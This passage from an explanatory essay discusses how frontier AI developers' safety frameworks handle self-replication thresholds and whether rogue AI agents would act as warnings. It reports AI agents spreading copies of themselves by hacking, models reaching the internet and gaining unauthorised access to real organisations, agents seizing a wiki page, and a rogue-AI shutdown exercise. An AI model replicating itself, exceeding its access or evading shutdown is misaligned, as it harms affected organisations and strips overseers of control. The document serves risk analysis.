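The case for tracking replication is strongest on the last criterion, since an agent that nobody could remove would clearly be irremediable. It is weaker on the causal path and on measurement, for the reasons Ngo gave. OpenAI's decision is therefore consistent with treating replication as a lower bound.

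OpenAI's definition is odd, though. It counts replication only if it amounts to severe harm without using abilities the company already tracks, such as hacking. Most of the replicating agents in the 2026 experiments spread by hacking, so they would fall under cybersecurity, which leaves very little for the replication category to cover. The only response listed for that category is to make replication a Tracked Category, and the framework does not specify what would trigger that.

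A critic of the 2025 framework objected that OpenAI was preparing only for dangers it could describe in detail. This is a fair worry about autonomous agents, which might do harm in ways nobody has foreseen. But a company that had to halt development over every danger it could not describe would never release anything, so it needs some way to choose which dangers justify halting.

Anthropic's September 2023 policy tied replication to action more directly. A model that reached 50% on the policy's autonomy tasks would need stronger security and other safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to more testing and preparation, but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic described the checkpoint as a step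 towards automated AI research and other abilities that might need similar attention, such as replication.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added one for models that can reason well enough to undermine human control, which could apply to an AI that never leaves the company's computers.

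Not every developer has moved in this direction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests self-replication as a separate risk area alongside deception and uncontrolled AI research.

The American companies' changes are defensible, because self-improvement and undermining control from inside a company are probably closer to disempowerment than copying is. But they made the changes shortly before models began to complete the full copying sequence, so the companies had no replication threshold to trigger a response when that happened.

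OpenAI has since started to rely less on thresholds for single abilities. In August 2026 it announced that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful behaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If developers always have to show that it is safe to continue, they depend less on a warning threshold to decide when to stop.

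### Whether rogue agents would serve as a warning

Without an agreed tripwire, people may need a real event to prompt them to act. One reader of Segerie's 2024 argument asked whether the first rogue agent, if it did not kill everyone, would be a valuable warning about more dangerous AI.

The forecaster who predicted in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's AI computing power developed this idea. This forecaster expects people to do most of the useful work on AI safety when the danger feels close. Weak rogue agents would make the danger visible, give defenders practice against intelligent nonhuman opponents, and push companies to check identities and secure their networks. The agents might cause disasters, but probably not permanent ones.

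This argument requires the agents to frighten people without doing too much harm. One reader replied that a good warning is as dramatic and does as little damage as possible. The Hugging Face break-in came close, because it resembled scenarios safety researchers had described and hurt almost nobody. Rogue agents might instead cause a steady stream of fraud and minor disruption that people learn to accept, much as most people leave spam to a filter even though it makes up nearly half of all email.

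The agents might not even seem like criminals. A participant in the 2024 debate knew of no law that prohibits an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeys the law. If such agents behaved like small businesses, people who worried about them would have to explain why these businesses were dangerous when millions of others had done no great harm. Many customers would not care who supplied a useful product. Some agents would probably be useful, which would make it even harder to win support for removing them.

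The response to the Hugging Face incident supports both sides. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It attributes the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, so it is hard to know how much the incident alone would have slowed training. Anthropic also identified three incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

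People drew different lessons from the incident. TechRadar's article, by a manager at a security company, treats it mainly as a reminder to look for unintended routes into sensitive systems. That is useful advice, but readers could follow it without reconsidering how fast companies should develop AI. An incident also can't warn people outside a company if the company keeps it secret. Fortune reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it.

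Even a warning that everyone accepts might come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington with participants including well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The fictional AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to shut it down worldwide and unplug the servers, but they still lost. The AI's speed depended on the game's assumptions, so the exercise cannot show how quickly a real AI would act. But even with such a clear warning, the players needed a few months of game time to complete the shutdown.
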